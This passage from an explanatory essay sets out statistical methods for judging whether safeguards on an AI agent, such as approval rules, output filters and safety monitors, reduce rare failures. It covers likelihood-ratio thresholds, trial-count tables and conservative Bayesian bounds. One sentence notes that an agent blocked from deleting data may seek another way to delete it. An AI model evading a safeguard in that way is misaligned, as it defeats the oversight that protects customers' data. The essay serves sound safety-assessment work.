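- L is the cost of adopting the new version if it doesn't help, divided by the cost of rejecting it if it does.
- O is the odds, before the test, that it doesn't help.

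Let Λ be the likelihood ratio for "doesn't help" over "helps", the inverse of the ratios in the table. After the test, the odds that the new version doesn't help are O × Λ. Adopting it has the lower expected cost when these odds, multiplied by L, are no more than 1. The company should therefore adopt the new version when

Λ ≤ τ, where τ = 1/(L × O).

Put the other way round, the evidence in favour of the new version must have a likelihood ratio of at least L × O.

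Suppose adopting a useless approval rule would waste $100,000 of employees' time, while rejecting a useful one would lose $1 million worth of data. L is then 0.1. If the rule is as likely to work as not, O is 1 and the required ratio is 0.1. A 0 to 0 result has a ratio of 1, which is above 0.1, so the company should adopt the rule even though the test provided no evidence for it.

Suppose the company plans to give the agent access to its customers' most valuable databases once the rule is in place. If the rule doesn't work, the damage could cost 100 times as much as an unnecessary delay. For someone who thinks the rule is as likely to work as not, the required ratio is then 100, and a result of 6 to 0 falls well short of it. For someone who thinks the rule is nine times as likely to fail as to work, the required ratio is 900. A result of 40 to 10 meets even that standard if the test is sound,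 but not if there is a 1% chance that it isn't.

Whether a result is decisive depends on the decision as well as the data. If the threshold, L × O, is at most 5 for everyone with a reasonable view, a result of 6 to 0 is decisive. If it is 900 for some of them, a decisive result would have to be something like 40 to 10.

The length of test needed rises only a little with higher stakes but a great deal with rarer failures. The next table uses Kaur's formula for a single system with no failures. It gives the number of failure-free trials needed to accept that the system has half the stated failure rate rather than the full rate, starting from even odds. L is now the harm from releasing an unsafe system divided by the harm from an unnecessary delay.

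| Failure rate to rule out | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 | 915 | 1,372 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 | 9,204 | 13,806 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 | 92,097 | 138,145 |

Each tenfold increase in L requires the same number of additional clean trials, because each one multiplies the evidence by the same factor. The pattern is similar in a comparison where the new version never fails. If the alternative hypothesis is that the new version halves the failure rate, the old version must fail 9 times for a ratio of 10, 17 times for 100 and 25 times for 1,000.

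The rule covers only two possibilities, that the new version helps by a stated amount or that it doesn't help. If the new version might also be more dangerous than the old one, for example because an approval requirement makes employees careless, the company has to account for that possibility and the harm it would cause.

### Borrowing confidence from the old system

Sometimes the best evidence that a new version is safer comes from its design. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Zhao and colleagues applied to driverless cars, combines such evidence with test results. It uses the least favourable prior that fits a few justified beliefs. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) extends the method to a new system that replaces an old one.

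One version of the method has these premises:

1. The assessor has confidence θ that each system meets a strict design goal, a failure rate of at most ε.
2. The assessor has confidence φ that the new system is no worse than the old one.
3. Each system has a constant failure rate, and its trials are independent.
4. The old system has completed n_A trials and the new one n_B, all without a failure.

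The aim is to show that the new system's failure rate is no higher than some limit p, which is less strict than ε. If φ is greater than θ, and θ is greater than one half, the lowest confidence that fits the premises is a/(a + b + c), where

a = (φ + θ − 1) × (1 − ε)^(n_A + n_B)

b = (1 − φ) × (1 − p)^(n_B)

c = (φ − θ) × (1 − p)^(n_A + n_B).

Term a is the case where both systems meet the goal. In b, the old system is almost perfect and the new one narrowly misses the limit. In c, both narrowly miss it.

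Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that its new agent fails in at most 1 in 1,000 runs. It is already 90% confident that each version meets a goal of at most 1 failure in 100,000 runs, and 95% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one. If it used only the 90% confidence in the new version, it would need 755 trials without a failure. Including the old version's record changes this number.

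| Clean trials of the old version | Clean trials needed from the new version |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 810 |
| 5,000 | about 170 |
| 100,000 | about 1,120 |

If the old version has a moderate record of 5,000 clean trials, the new version needs less than a quarter of the testing it otherwise would. But if the old version has 100,000 clean trials, the new version needs more testing than if the company had ignored the old one. The longer record is evidence that the old version is almost perfect, but the premises still allow the belief that the new version is just bad enough to miss the limit. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to that belief, because experience wouldn't normally support it. Ruling it out requires another justified premise, such as that the new version is just as likely to be an improvement when the old one is very good.

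The method can make a 0 to 0 result more useful, but it doesn't show that the new version is safer. The company starts from the claim that the new version is no worse than the old one and uses the method to calculate a limit on the new version's failure rate. Salako and colleagues leave failures by the old system to future work, so this form of the method can't use a 6 to 0 result.

The second premise is strongest when a safety monitor is added to an otherwise unchanged system. If the monitor can only stop dangerous actions, every failure of the new system would also have been a failure of the old one, so the new rate can't be higher. A simple program that blocks deletions without approval comes close to meeting this condition. But an AI agent may respond to the block by looking for another way to delete the data, and employees may check the agent's work less carefully. Retraining the model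 fits the premise even less well, because it can change the agent's behaviour on every task.

The other premises are also harder to justify for AI. Salako and colleagues say that φ should reflect how often similar changes have reduced reliability in the past, but developers of AI agents have few such records. Confidence in the design goal usually comes from checking the design, and Zhao and colleagues note that engineers can't yet prove a machine-learning system's design correct. They suggest that a simple safety subsystem without machine learning could provide some of that confidence. A constant failure rate is also doubtful if attackers learn from earlier attempts or the developer keeps updating the model.

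Similar beliefs can lead to quite different results, so assessors may be tempted to state their beliefs in whatever form gives the most favorable result. Salako and colleagues call doing so "an unethical and dangerous practice". The company should write down its premises and the evidence for them before it calculates anything.

### Choosing without a decisive result

Most comparisons of rare failures will end without a decisive result, but the company still has to choose. The same trials can often measure an intervention's drawbacks precisely. If the old agent completes 90% of its tasks and the new one 85%, 1,000 runs of each are enough to detect the difference. After a result of 4 failures to 0, the company can then weigh a probable but unproven gain in safety against a known loss of five tasks in every hundred.

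The company may not have to choose between the two interventions. If an approval rule and an output filter each stop half of the failures, independently of each other, using both leaves a quarter. The larger reduction is also easier to detect. At a baseline rate of 1 in 1,000, the company needs about 17,400 trials per arm to test the combination, compared with 47,000 for either one alone. Adding the second intervention helps less if both miss the same failures, and the benefit can disappear if employees approve deletions without reading them because they trust the filter. The company should therefore test the combination instead of multiplying the separate results.

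The company could also adopt the new version provisionally and keep collecting data. If customers give the agent 100,000 tasks a month, the company can randomly assign half to each version. At the same baseline failure rate, one month would give about an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate. The company should decide beforehand what result would make it switch back, and use a statistical test that allows for repeated checks. This approach is acceptable only if the company can notice failures and repair the damage, for example by restoring records from a backup. The company should not use it to compare safeguards against a failure that could kill people or that nobody would discover.

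When the data are inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof usually loses. At a baseline failure rate of 0.3%, a test with 1,000 runs per version usually fails to detect even an intervention that prevents every failure, so a company that adds safeguards only after a significant result will reject almost all the effective ones. If it removes safeguards whenever a test shows no significant harm from removing them, it will remove effective ones just as easily. When a mistake would be catastrophic and a safeguard is cheap, the burden should fall on whoever wants to do without it.

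Kaplow (2024) examines how strong evidence must be for a court to find someone liable, and distinguishes the likelihood ratio from the probability that a claim is true given the evidence. A test provides only the likelihood ratio. To make a decision, someone must also choose the prior odds (O) and the relative losses from each kind of error (L), and the company isn't neutral about either. It bears the losses from a delay, while its customers or the public may bear most of the harm from a failure. If it counts only its own losses and sets L at 10, it needs half as many clean trials as a regulator who counts everyone's losses and sets L at 100. Kaur's reporting template calls for laboratories to publish the L and O behind their threshold, so that outsiders can redo the calculation with their own values.
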